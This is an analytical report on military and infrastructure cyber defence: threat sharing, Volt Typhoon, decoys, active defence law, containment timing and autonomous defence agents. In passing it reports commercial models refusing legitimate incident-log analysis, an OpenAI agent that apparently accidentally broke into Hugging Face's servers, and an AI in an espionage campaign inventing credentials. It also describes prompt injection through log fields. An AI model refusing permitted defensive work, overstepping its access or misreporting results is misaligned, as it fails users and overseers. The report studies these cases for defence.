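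The European Union is building a network between governments. Under its Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, member states can set up national cyber hubs, and three or more can link theirs in a cross-border hub to pool data on threats. A cross-border hub that learns of a possible large-scale incident must warn the authorities in other member states "without undue delay", but there is no fixed deadline in hours. Coverage depends on which governments join, and the hubs don't yet have a public success like CRISP's.

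The law that protects US companies when they share such data has lately been renewed only for short periods. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress then renewed it until 30 September 2026, according to the American Public Power Association's *Grid Security Issue Brief* (2026). Ball told Congress that a lapse would not immediately harm the E-ISAC's own operations, but he wanted the law renewed because it encourages companies to share.

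### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a good test of all these methods because the group tries to do nothing that looks like an attack. It breaks into American infrastructure and stays there, apparently so that China can cause disruption later. Ball dates its activity to mid-2021. If that is right, the group was active for about 15 months before CRISP reported it and nearly two years before Microsoft and CISA exposed it in May 2023. It probably started earlier, because US agencies said in February 2024 that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years.

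The group often gets in through publicly known flaws and routes its traffic through hacked home and small-office routers. Once inside, it relies on "living off the land", meaning it uses legitimate tools already on the victim's computers. For example, an administrator may use a standard Windows command to copy the database of user accounts when setting up a new server, and an intruder can use the same command to steal every password hash in the organisation.

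Signature detection works poorly when an intruder uses the same tools as administrators, because there may be no malicious file to recognise. A rule that flags a command will also flag every administrator who uses it. Suppose administrators use such tools 2,000 times a day and the intruder uses them twice. If a rule flags every use, only about one alarm in a thousand will be correct. Anomaly detection does better if it takes into account who ran the command, on which machine, and what happened next, such as a large file leaving for an unfamiliar address. But that takes detailed logs from many machines, which a small utility may not keep. A decoy account is useful because it can reveal an intruder even when the intruder's tools are ordinary.

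The municipal utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, found the Volt Typhoon group in its network through an outside warning and its own sensors. The FBI and other agencies told the utility that the group was probably targeting it. Around the same time, the utility was installing monitoring equipment from Dragos with a federally funded grant. Its staff quickly found the intruders, a Dragos team removed them, and the utility then redesigned its network. This account comes from Dragos, which sells the equipment, and it doesn't show whether the warning or the equipment would have been enough alone.

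The same caution applies to a figure that CIO Influence quotes from Dragos's chief executive. In 2025, organisations with comprehensive monitoring of their industrial networks found and contained ransomware there in 5 days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Companies that pay for full monitoring probably also have more staff and better plans, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the sensors.

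Early reporting by CRISP let some utilities prepare, but it did not end Volt Typhoon's campaign, and the group has remained active since. Ball also says that no cyber attack has yet cut off power to customers in North America. This is weak evidence that warning works, because Volt Typhoon may not have tried to cause an outage.

### AI-assisted detection in 2026

AI could help most by reviewing unread alarms. Suppose a model reviews all 10,090 of the corps's alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, but also 10% of the true ones. Analysts then receive 81 true alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half are real, and even low-ranking machines are still watched.

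Nobody seems to have published figures like these for a military network. The public evidence as of 2026 is mainly demonstrations, such as the NGC2 monitoring tools that automatically quarantined an application, and reviews of other research. One review, *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations*, describes studies in which language models sort security data and speed up decisions. It also reports that learning systems that defend networks can fail when attackers change tactics, and that attackers can sometimes fool such a system into behaving as if it were working correctly. The review draws mostly on abstracts and gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

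Such a model is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because attackers can put instructions in a file name or username that will appear in the logs. The model should therefore be able to rank alarms but not delete them, and alarms from decoy accounts should go straight to a person.

AI is making sector warnings less useful. The review describes PromptLock, a research demonstration of ransomware that uses a language model to write new attack code on each run. File hashes from one victim may not match those at the next, so organisations will have to share descriptions of behaviour, which are harder to turn into automatic rules. In another project, Auto Exploit, researchers used AI to turn published descriptions and fixes of software flaws into working attacks, some in less than fifteen minutes and for about a dollar each. If a warning about a new flaw takes two days to reach the corps, it may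 arrive long after the attack.

### Harder conditions in a headquarters

Classification slows strategic warning the most. If an intelligence agency releases the network addresses an adversary uses, it may reveal how it got them, and the adversary can then change them. The contractor's engineer who could search for those addresses may not have a clearance. CyberSentry partly solves this problem. CISA's *CyberSentry Program Launches Webpage* explains that the government runs the program's sensors and can use sensitive information in them before releasing it more widely. Armed forces could similarly load secret signatures into sealed sensors on less secret networks. The operator would learn that a machine needs isolating but not why, so an officer whose plan depends on that machine would have to place a good deal of trust in the warning. Allies may also refuse to host sealed sensors.

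Anomaly detection works less well when network traffic changes, and in war it changes constantly. A power company's network behaves much the same from week to week, but on the night before the river crossing, brigades move, officers sign in from new places and message traffic may triple. Even if the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1%, 30 million events produce 30,000 false alarms, and the rate will probably rise because so much behaviour is new. Analysts may respond by making the detector less sensitive just when an attacker is most likely to act. Recording normal traffic during exercises, separately for each phase of an operation, would help somewhat. Rules based on what should never happen in any phase are more reliable. For example, nobody has a reason to use a decoy account, and the weather application should never change a bridge's load limit.

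An enemy can also set off alarms on purpose to exhaust the analysts. If analysts have time to check 300 of the corps's 10,090 daily alarms, chosen at random, they will find between two and three real ones on average. An attacker who adds 20,000 harmless probes a day cuts that to fewer than one. Axelsson cites an old rule from physical security that a burglar should strike during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. Analysts in a cyber battle also have other work to do. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* describes Locked Shields 2019, an exercise in which 24 teams had to keep services running, fight off attackers and write regular reports at the same time. The Swedish team alone used more than twenty chat channels.

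Software can merge alerts from 20,000 similar probes into one line, and staff can give alerts from vital systems and decoy accounts a separate queue so that a flood of other alerts doesn't bury them. Analysts should not switch off the rule that the probes keep triggering, because the attacker may be trying to get it disabled before the real attack. They should treat the flood as a warning and check the systems it is drawing attention away from.

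## Hunting and deceiving intruders, and acting outside one's own network

A sensor raises an alarm only when an intruder does something the sensor can recognise. Defenders who don't want to wait for an alarm can search their own network for intruders, plant false targets in it, or break into the computers the attack comes from. People have called all three "active defence", although searching one's own network is routine work and breaking into other computers may violate international law.

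### What people mean by active defence

The Pentagon's 2011 cyber strategy described active cyber defence as a real-time ability to discover, detect, analyse and mitigate threats and vulnerabilities. The definition emphasised speed and left open whose computers a defender could act on.

Denning (2013), in *Framework and Principles for Active Cyber Defense*, compares cyber defence to air defence, where shooting at an incoming bomber is active and using camouflage or shelters is passive. Software that blocks a hostile connection is therefore active, so active defence includes much everyday security work and is not the same as "hacking back" into an attacker's computers. Denning and Strawser, in *Active Cyber Defense*, take their definitions from US air-defence doctrine and judge the ethics of each measure by where its effects fall, whether the owners of the affected computers cooperate, what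 kind of effects it has, and how much of it is automatic.

Robert M. Lee, who later founded Dragos, defined active defence more narrowly in 2015. His "sliding scale" has five categories: architecture, passive defence, active defence, intelligence and offence. He defines active defence as the work of analysts who look for intruders inside their own network, respond to them and learn from them, and he places counter-attacks under offence.

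Other definitions of active cyber defense include much more. In *Active Cyber Defense*, Lachow (2013) applies the term to a range of actions that engage an adversary before and during an incident, and the Japanese government uses it for entering foreign servers.

The activities fit on one scale, from the defender's own logs to somebody else's server:

| Activity | Whose computers | Who has to agree |
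|---|---|---|
| Hunting for intruders | One's own | The network's owner |
| Decoy machines and false plans | One's own | The owner and the planning staff |
| Hunting in an ally's network | The ally's | The ally |
| A planted file that reports where somebody opened it | Unknown in advance | Depends on national law |
| Having a hosting company switch off a server | A third party's | The company or a court |
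| Entering a server to see what is on it | The attacker's or a third party's | A national government, and perhaps the host country |
| Deleting malware there, or disabling the server | The attacker's or a third party's | The same, usually at a higher level |

Lee's definition of "active defence" covers the first two rows, and Denning's can extend to the last. A commander who approves "active defence" may therefore mean log searches, while an operator takes it as permission to delete files in another country. To avoid this confusion, orders should name the activity and the network.

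### Hunting

Hunting means searching for an intruder that no alarm has detected. It is a repeating cycle, and the example below follows one round in the fictional corps, with illustrative figures.

1. **Hypothesis.** Analysts pick something an intruder might be doing that would leave traces. They suspect that somebody is using the support account of the route optimiser's vendor when no engineer is at work.
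2. **Data.** They collect 30 days of sign-in records and the vendor's list of support visits.
3. **Search.** The account signed in 300 times, and 270 of those match a visit.
4. **Finding.** The vendor can explain 27 of the other 30, because engineers forgot to record their visits. The last three came at 02:00 from a machine in the weather application's zone, and nobody can explain them.
5. **New detection rule.** From now on, any sign-in without a recorded visit raises an alarm. Over the past month the rule would have produced 27 false alarms, so the staff also make engineers record a visit before the account will open.

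The analysts then move to another hypothesis, and software keeps checking the old one.

Most hunts find nothing, and how much an empty hunt should reassure the staff depends on the data they had. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder is present and a hunt would find 60% of such intruders. After an empty hunt, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9), or about 4%. If two of the three computing sites kept no logs and the hunt would find only 20% of intruders, the chance falls only to 8%. The staff should record what they could not see as well as what they looked for.

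Skilled threat hunters are scarce. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018), a paper from a NATO research project, proposed software agents that would patrol military networks, find malware and destroy it, mostly without human help. Theron and colleagues expected experts to be few, human reactions too slow and communication links unreliable. They presented a design but no test results. An agent with permission to delete software would also be valuable for an attacker to capture.

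### Decoys and moving targets

Decoy credentials reveal an intruder who tries them, and larger deceptions also waste the intruder's time. A simple decoy host answers network scans as a real computer would but does nothing else. It takes little work to run, and an intruder who spends an hour on it may still not know why every attack fails. A more elaborate decoy lets the intruder in and offers files to read. Defenders learn more about the intruder this way, but they have to fill the decoy with believable files, keep them current, and make sure the intruder cannot use it to reach real machines.

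A false plan might show the armoured brigade crossing at a ford ten kilometres north of the real site. Planners need time to work out its timings, fuel and routes, and the rest of the corps's visible activity has to fit it too. If enemy drones film bridging equipment moving south, the enemy may infer from the false plan that the corps is trying to hide the southern crossing.

Moving-target defence changes details of the network, such as the servers' addresses, so that what an intruder has learned goes out of date. Suppose an intruder needs four hours to turn an address into a working attack. If the address changes every six hours and the intruder learns it at a random moment, the attack will be ready before the next change one time in three. If the address changes every two hours, the attack will never be ready in time.

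The drawback is that legitimate programs have to follow each address change. If one change in 200 fails and cuts a program off, changing addresses every six hours causes a fault about every 50 days, and changing them every two hours causes one about every 17 days. Analysts also need a record of which machine had which address at any time, or they cannot interpret their logs. An intruder who controls a program that receives the new addresses automatically will receive them too, so the method works best against people still looking for a way in.

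### The Tularosa study

The best experiment on decoys used professional red-teamers, who are paid to attack networks to test them. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes the experiment's design, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses how far the attackers got.

The analysis covered 123 of the 139 participants. Each worked alone for a day on an identical simulated network with 50 real computers, playing a spy group that already had a foothold and wanted to learn as much as it could. Researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, two of which also had 50 simple decoys on their network. One of the groups with decoys and one of the groups without them read a warning that there might be deception.

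The table gives two measures of progress. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows, and the researchers had left several machines open to it.

| Group | People | Successful attacks each person reported, on average | EternalBlue alerts on real machines, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
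| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys clearly slowed the attackers and worked best when combined with a warning, which suggests that defenders don't have to keep decoys secret. Warned participants ran into a decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 for those who weren't warned, apparently because they went looking for the trick. One of them wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." Unwarned participants who faced decoys often repeated a failed attack many times and blamed their tools.

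The effect of a warning without decoys is harder to judge. It was associated with fewer reported successes but made almost no difference to EternalBlue attacks on real machines.

In the decoy groups, 52% of the commands that included a machine's address were directed at a decoy. Half the machines were decoys, so random choice would produce roughly the same result. The decoys seem to have worked mainly because intruders couldn't tell them from real machines, so their number matters. A headquarters that adds five decoys to 50 real machines should expect a much smaller effect than Tularosa's.

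The result on stolen files was weaker. Thirteen people without decoys and six with them took valuable files, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers ran many comparisons and left out the non-significant ones for lack of space. Some of the figures are also inconsistent, since the combined average of 1.4 reported successes for the two decoy groups is lower than either group's own average.

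The setting also favored the decoys. There were no human defenders, participants faced no consequences if caught, and they had only a day, while a state's hackers may have months. Confusion and frustration caused part of the effect, and nobody knows whether an AI agent attacking a network would react the same way. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Senft (2023), in *EXPLORATORY DATA ANALYSIS OF DEFENSIVE CYBER DECEPTION EXPERIMENTATION*, reanalyzed the same data.

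### When a false plan fools the wrong reader

A false plan that can deceive an intruder can also deceive the corps. If the AI assistant finds the false plan for the northern ford in the data layer, it may send fuel trucks there, or blend the real and false plans into a summary that matches neither. A supply officer who opens the wrong folder could make the same mistake. An ally who receives the file would be even less likely to notice that the plan is false.

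The assistant's software can refuse decoy files by checking them against a secret list of their hashes. Labelling the files "decoy" would also alert the intruder. But the hash check fails if somebody has edited a false plan or pasted it into an email. Theron and colleagues required their defensive agents never to deceive friendly agents or human operators, but did not explain how to guarantee this.

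Several precautions together would reduce the risk:

- Keep false plans on separate machines, outside the data layer, and let the assistant read only from an approved list of places.
- Put an invented place name, such as "Hill 311B", in every false plan. Ordinary software then blocks any draft or order that contains it.
- Tell one officer in each planning team which plans are false, and give that officer the power to stop an order.
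- Never use the decoy machines' files to train or fine-tune a model.

The invented name also works as an alarm, since a draft that mentions Hill 311B proves that a false plan has leaked into real work. The alarm fails if the assistant's summary leaves the name out. If the corps cannot keep false plans away from its planning software, it should use only decoy hosts, which contain no false plans that the software could treat as real.

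### The Air Force's plan to impose costs

In August 2026 Lt. Gen. Thomas Hensley, who commands the US Air Force's cyber organisation, described a new defensive campaign plan. Breaking Defense's *With AI hackers in mind, Air Forces Cyber develops defensive ‘campaign plan’* lists its four lines of effort:

- **Harden and blunt.** Monitor networks constantly, respond to incidents and hunt for intruders with specialised equipment.
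- **Deliberate defence.** Put key networks first, including nuclear command and control, global logistics and critical infrastructure.
- **Proactive cost imposition.** Make attackers pay for attacking.
- **Defensive architecture design.** Build in zero trust, stronger identity checks and microsegmentation.

The third line covers almost the whole scale. Hensley spoke of sending attackers messages, confusing them and diverting them to waste their time. Decoys on the Air Force's own network could do all of this. He then asked, "What is it that we can do to attack them for attacking us?" He gave no examples and did not say who would approve such an attack. An offensive plan from the previous year has not been described publicly, so outsiders cannot tell where the defensive plan stops.

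### Whether to act outside one's own network

Suppose the corps traces its intruder's traffic to a dental clinic's router in an allied country. The enemy has hacked the router and uses it to relay commands. Should the corps's government break into the router and delete the enemy's software?

One argument for acting outside one's own network is speed. A server that attacks the corps may also be attacking fifty other organisations, and disabling it protects them all faster than a warning could. Another argument is deterrence. Ichida (2026), in *The Reality of Japan's Active Cyber Defense*, reviews US and British operations since the late 2010s and concludes that publicising them has made attackers take the risk of retaliation more seriously. His evidence is official statements and press reports about those operations. It doesn't show which attacks they deterred, and nobody outside the attackers'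 own governments is likely to know.

Ichida also describes a problem with the speed argument. A counter-attack takes time because it needs reconnaissance, a weakness to exploit and a way in. In 2017 one US military lawyer complained that such operations also needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. A government can counter-attack within minutes only if it has already broken into the attacker's systems and stayed there. That means doing to others in peacetime what Volt Typhoon has done to American utilities, though perhaps for a different purpose.

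Mistaken attribution is a serious danger because attackers route traffic through several countries, use hacked machines and leave false clues. A government can stop the traffic if it knows only that a particular router is relaying it, but it needs far more evidence to identify who is behind the router, which it must do correctly to punish the attacker and deter further attacks.

Third parties can suffer even if the attribution is correct. The clinic owns the router, and a faulty deletion could cut off its telephone and access to patient records. Denning and Strawser argue that active defences can be ethical, and they examine two that worked without harming innocent people. The 2011 US operation against Coreflood, a network of infected computers, shows how much care that can take. A court let the authorities replace the criminals' control servers, and the replacements sent infected computers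 in the United States a command to stop running the malware. The attacker was a criminal gang, which could not retaliate with military force.

A state may not be able to tell whether someone who has entered its server wants to delete one program or prepare a larger attack, and during a crisis it may assume the worst.

Finally, disabling the router reveals to the enemy that the corps has found the intrusion. It also exposes the method used to get into the router, which the enemy can then block elsewhere. Analysts who were secretly reading the router's traffic lose their source, and the enemy may need only minutes to switch to another hacked router.

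The corps can get most of the benefit by acting on its own network. It can block the router's address at its own boundary immediately, without asking anybody, and pass the address to the ally. Action abroad makes more sense when one server controls attacks on many victims who cannot all block it in time, and when the government has good evidence about who owns the server.

### The law for armed forces, allies and utilities

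To act outside their own networks, armed forces need authority under their own country's law and a justification under international law. Ichida reports that the United States relies on the right of self-defence and on two titles of its legal code, and that Britain has given authority to its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and its National Cyber Force. These legal grounds do not automatically allow a corps commander to enter a foreign server.

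Three international rules matter outside war: the ban on the use of force, the ban on intervention in other states' affairs, and respect for sovereignty. States disagree about how these rules apply when an operation breaks nothing and hurts nobody. Ichida cites the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who finds no settled view on when such an operation counts as force. In an armed conflict, the laws of war also require attackers to target only military objectives and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. Both requirements are hard to apply to a clinic's router that relays enemy commands.

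An ally whose territory contains the router may regard secret entry as a breach of sovereignty, even if the purpose is friendly. Asking first may take hours, but the ally can then seize the router lawfully and preserve the evidence. Allies can also agree on a procedure in advance. In its "hunt forward" operations, US Cyber Command installs detection equipment in other countries' networks. This is slower than entering a server uninvited, but it gives both sides information.

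Private utilities have much less freedom. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on computer crime, forbids entering someone else's computer without authorisation, and having been attacked is not a general defence. Some companies seem to have done it anyway. Lachow mentions a survey in which 36% of 180 companies admitted to retaliatory hacking, though the sample was small and respondents may have understood the term differently.

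The Carnegie Endowment (2017) argues for letting companies do more to defend themselves, within principles that limit the risk. It compares them to shipowners, who hired guards when navies could not stop pirates. Governments resisted this practice at first and then accepted it. The Heritage Foundation's *Next Steps for U.S. Cybersecurity in the Trump Administration* likewise argues that Congress should permit a limited, closely monitored set of private responses, because much active defence is neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal. The comparison with piracy is weak on the most important point, which is identifying the attacker. A guard can see pirates climbing the side of the ship, but a utility sees only the address of a machine that probably belongs to another victim. A power company is better off hunting for intruders and planting decoys in its own network, and reporting what it finds.

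### Japan's law of 2025

Japan's parliament passed two active cyber defence acts in May 2025. One covers reporting, data collection and oversight. The other changes existing laws to let the police and the military, called the Self-Defense Forces, enter and neutralise attacking servers.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025) summarises the approvals that Japan's bill requires. Specially trained police officers need consent from an independent oversight commission before acting against a server, but if there is no time, they inform it afterwards. If the server is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister. The prime minister can bring in the Self-Defense Forces against a sophisticated foreign attack on the government or critical infrastructure. The Self-Defense Forces may also act to protect their own systems and those of US forces in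 Japan, so a US headquarters there could benefit from powers that its own commander doesn't have.

Japan's active cyberdefense operations began on 1 October 2026. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026), police and troops can delete harmful programs from servers once they detect signs of an attack, and a commission assesses whether they acted properly. A senior official quoted in TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) compared the new power to the ability to strike enemy bases.

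Japan can now act against servers, but it does not yet have its main tool for finding them, the power to collect communications data. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) notes that this power does not take effect until November 2027. It is also the most disputed part of the strategy. Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) reports concern that peacetime monitoring could violate the constitution's guarantee of confidential communications. The bill's supporters answer that it excludes purely domestic traffic collected without consent and filters out everything unrelated to attacks.

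Ichida also sees practical gaps. Japan has no prepared access to attackers' systems, its police and military answer to different ministers, and it is unclear which agency may spy on a suspected attacker to confirm who it is. These gaps make it difficult to act fast and raise the risk of blaming the wrong party.

The government does not appear to have announced a first use. In late October it again promised to disable attacking computers (Ziegler's *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an* (2026)). In early November it announced an emergency package after intruders had breached dozens of companies and agencies (SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026)). A few weeks is too short a time to judge whether the law deters anybody.

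### Watch the intruder or evict at once

The corps has no authority over foreign servers, but it can often choose how to respond to an intruder on its own network. At 22:00 on Wednesday, about 30 hours before the river crossing, an intruder opens a false plan on a decoy server. The staff can lock the intruder out now, or watch for a while to try to learn whether the intruder has another way into the network.

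Suppose there is a 40% chance that an intruder has a second way in, and a 50% chance that an intruder who keeps it after being evicted will spoil the real plan. Evicting the intruder immediately then leaves a 20% chance that the plan is spoiled. If a second way in exists, watching the intruder has a 30% chance of revealing it within 2 hours, 50% within 6 hours, and 60% within 24 hours. But every hour of watching risks the intruder leaving the decoy and damaging the real plan before anyone can react.

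For 2 hours at a 2% hourly risk, the calculation is:

risk while watching + risk afterwards = (1 − 0.98²) + 0.98² × (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5) = 17%

| Time spent watching | Total risk at 2% an hour | Total risk at 0.2% an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 2 hours | 17% | 14% |
| 6 hours | 20% | 11% |
| 24 hours | 43% | 12% |

If the decoy is poorly isolated, watching the intruder briefly is slightly better than evicting them immediately, but watching for long is much worse. Six hours is best when the decoy is well isolated, and watching longer adds more risk than knowledge. The staff will never know these probabilities precisely, but they can find out beforehand how well the decoy is isolated, which matters most here. The intruder also used a real account to reach the decoy, so the higher hourly risk is the realistic one unless the staff can quietly limit what that account can do.

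Watching an intruder also takes up analysts' time, and a clever intruder may recognise the decoy and stay there to keep them busy. The commander should therefore set rules for watching before any intruder appears. For this corps, the rules might allow two hours at most, put one named officer in charge, and require immediate eviction if the intruder touches the sign-in service, the bridge database or the screen that releases orders. On Thursday night, with the brigade already moving towards the river, the corps should evict any intruder immediately, because its staff would have no time to use what they learned by watching.

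## Containing an intrusion in time

Evicting an intruder on Thursday night protects the crossing only if the staff finish before the intruder reaches something vital. The intruder's speed largely determines how long the staff have. The headquarters has more control over its own speed, because much of the delay usually comes from finding out who may order the eviction.

### Six steps and who may order them

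At 21:00 on Thursday, someone tries to log in to the decoy account "backup-admin" from the server that runs the corps's weather application. The table shows the response. The roles are examples, since armies divide these powers differently.

| Step | In this case | Who may authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Check that no colleague was testing the decoy | Duty analyst |
| Judge the effect on the mission | Look up weather in the dependency table: the corps can do without the feed for 5 hours | Operations duty officer |
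| Choose the smallest effective containment | Quarantine the weather application and get a spoken forecast | One account or application: duty analyst. A zone or a data feed: head of network defence. The data layer or the sign-in service: chief of staff |
| Preserve evidence | Copy the server's memory and logs | Duty analyst |
| Evict | Close the flaw, and change every password and key the intruder could have read | Head of network defence, at a time the operations officer accepts |
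| Watch for return | Look for the same tools and addresses on other machines | Head of network defence, who also decides when to stop |

Only the commander may disconnect the corps from all other networks, which is a much bigger decision.

Before settling for the smallest containment step, the analyst should check where else the weather server's passwords and keys work. If the intruder has already copied an administrator's password from that server, quarantining the application does little except reveal that somebody has noticed.

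Responders collect evidence after containment because copying a server's memory takes time, and a quarantined server can do little harm meanwhile. They collect it before evicting the intruder because restarting the server wipes its memory, which may hold the only copy of the intruder's tools.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, went through most of this sequence in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the stolen credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. To find out what the intruder had touched, it used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

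Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because a request containing real attack commands looks like an attack. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. A headquarters should install and test such a model before it needs one, especially since it could not send logs from a secret network to an outside supplier.

In *Agentic AI and Cyber Espionage*, Gowri R (2026) recommends that defence organisations require human approval before anyone disables an operational system or revokes access. The corps follows this advice for the data layer, but it may not have time to get approval for a single account or application.

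### The timing condition

Winn Schwartau, an American security writer, proposed "time-based security" in the 1990s. He argued that a protection is good enough if it holds an attacker up for longer than the defender needs to detect the attack and react. With the reaction split into a decision and an action, the condition is:

attacker's time to reach a vital system > detection + decision + action

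The table applies it to the corps, with illustrative times in minutes.

| Response | Detection + decision + action | Attacker needs 30 minutes | Attacker needs 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst seeks permission | 10 + 45 + 5 = 60 | Fails by 30 | Fails by 50 |
| The analyst or software has permission already | 10 + 1 + 5 = 16 | Holds, with 14 to spare | Fails by 6 |

A decision can easily take 45 minutes even when everyone is working on it. The analyst has to find the right officer, explain the alarm and wait while that officer asks what the corps would lose. Defenders in the Locked Shields 2019 exercise rated its difficulty at 4.3 out of 5 and their workload at 3.9, according to *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations*, even though their attackers worked at human speed.

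Deciding faster no longer helps against the 10-minute attacker, because detection alone takes 10 minutes. The corps has to detect the intruder sooner or make the route longer. Two more boundaries that each delay the attacker by 4 minutes would raise the attacker's time to 18 minutes, just enough for the 16-minute response.

The condition is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table, because attackers vary. If they need 30 minutes on average but are equally likely to succeed in any given minute, 41% would finish before a 16-minute response and 86% before a 60-minute one. Even the slower response would stop the remaining 14%. Shortening any delay therefore helps, even when the total stays above the attackers' average time.

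### How fast intruders move

The most widely quoted measure is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second machine. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout time for criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest at 27 seconds. It describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. One intruder began copying data out within four minutes of getting in (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*).

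These figures cover criminals CrowdStrike noticed, and state hackers may prefer to move slowly and quietly. Breakout is only the first move, and getting from the weather server to the bridge database would probably take several. Thirty minutes is therefore a fair guess for a quick attacker in the corps's network, but nobody has measured it.

Attackers have handed more of their work to AI since 2025. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how a group that the company judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 companies and government agencies. As Gowri R relates, Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The model sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret, so its operators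 could not rely on everything it reported.

In September 2026, Google described an attacker who used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours, according to ITPro. The software scanned for weaknesses, fixed its own problems as it went and changed its network addresses without help.

Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Russian-speaking hackers had run an attack on French websites in which AI did everything, from finding the flaw to breaking in. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) explains that the system watched widely used software for fixes, compared the code before and after each one to work out which flaw it had closed, then wrote an attack and launched it.

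The intruder at Hugging Face was also an AI agent, but it came from OpenAI, apparently by accident. It gained administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI did not realise its agent was responsible until 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to help revoke stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and a headquarters should expect to do the same.

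In these cases, AI saved attackers days of preparation and let them attack many targets at once, but none shows an AI system reaching a well-defended vital system in ten minutes. Thirteen hours is a long time by the corps's standards. The weekend may have been part of Hugging Face's trouble, given that the company has since changed its alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day. Google also found that the automated tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. An attacker who moves three times faster may therefore be easier to detect, though defenders cannot count on this remaining true.

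### When software may act alone

A response without a human decision is faster, but it also shuts down applications that have nothing wrong with them. Let *p* be the probability that an intruder really controls the application. If the software waits, the corps can expect to lose *p* × the cost of a breach. If it quarantines the application, the corps can expect to lose (1 − *p*) × the cost of the outage. (With a real intruder, the staff would have to take the application down anyway, so that outage doesn't count.) Quarantine is therefore better when:

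*p* > outage cost ÷ (outage cost + breach cost)

Suppose a breach costs 100 planning-hours, each being an hour's work by one planner.

| What the software isolates | Outage cost | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|
| One application | 2 planning-hours | 2 ÷ 102 = 2% |
| The data layer | 12 planning-hours | 12 ÷ 112 = 11% |

Software should therefore quarantine a single application on quite weak evidence, but should need much better evidence before acting on the data layer. The thresholds depend on some generous assumptions. If quarantine stops the intruder only half the time, they rise to 4% for an application and 19% for the data layer. If an analyst could settle the question in 15 minutes, and the intruder had only a 20% chance of doing the damage in that time, waiting would put 20 planning-hours at risk instead of 100. The thresholds would then be 9% and 38%.

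The losses also depend on timing. Isolating the data layer on a quiet afternoon may lose the staff 12 planning-hours, but doing so an hour before the corps has to issue its orders may lose them 40, which raises the threshold to 29%. The operations officer should set these figures for each phase of an operation, as the staff already do for the minimum that must keep working.

The software has to group related alarms before it applies the rule, or the resulting quarantines can do more damage than the intruder. The corps's sensors produce 236 alarms a day on its vital systems, of which 36 are true. That is about one in seven, well above the 2% threshold. But if all 36 come from the same intruder, there is only one breach to prevent, and the 200 false quarantines could take up 400 planning-hours a day. Counted by incident, the chance of a real intrusion is 1 in 201, or 0.5%, which is well below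 the threshold. The software therefore also needs better evidence than one sensor gives.

*P* is hard to estimate. A monitoring tool may give an event a "risk score" of 80, but staff can't use that score in the rule until they have checked what share of past events with the same score were real intrusions. Few headquarters have had enough real intrusions to do this, so they also need attacks staged by testers.

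The Army's one public example, the automatic quarantine in the NGC2 tests that Axios reported, is at the least disruptive end of the scale. It affected one application out of more than 40, so acting first and checking afterwards makes sense even if most such alarms prove false. The Army has not said what the application had done. It also has not said how long the tools took, which outsiders would need to know to apply the timing condition, or how long soldiers went without the application, which they would need to work out the threshold.

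### Defence agents and simulated contests

A quarantine rule covers only the next step in a response. Researchers have long wanted software that can plan the whole response, particularly for machines that no specialist can reach. Theron and colleagues designed their NATO agent for vehicles keeping radio silence and systems cut off by a broken link. They would also use agents on command systems in combat, but would leave office systems, and command systems in peacetime, to ordinary monitoring by people.

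The agent has five functions:

1. **Sensing.** It collects data about the machine and about itself, and compares them with patterns it has learned.
2. **Planning.** If something looks wrong, it draws possible responses from a stored list, predicts their effects and drops any that break its constraints.
3. **Collaboration.** If it cannot find a good answer alone, it asks other agents, a central command or a person.
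4. **Execution.** It acts, then checks whether the action worked and what else changed.
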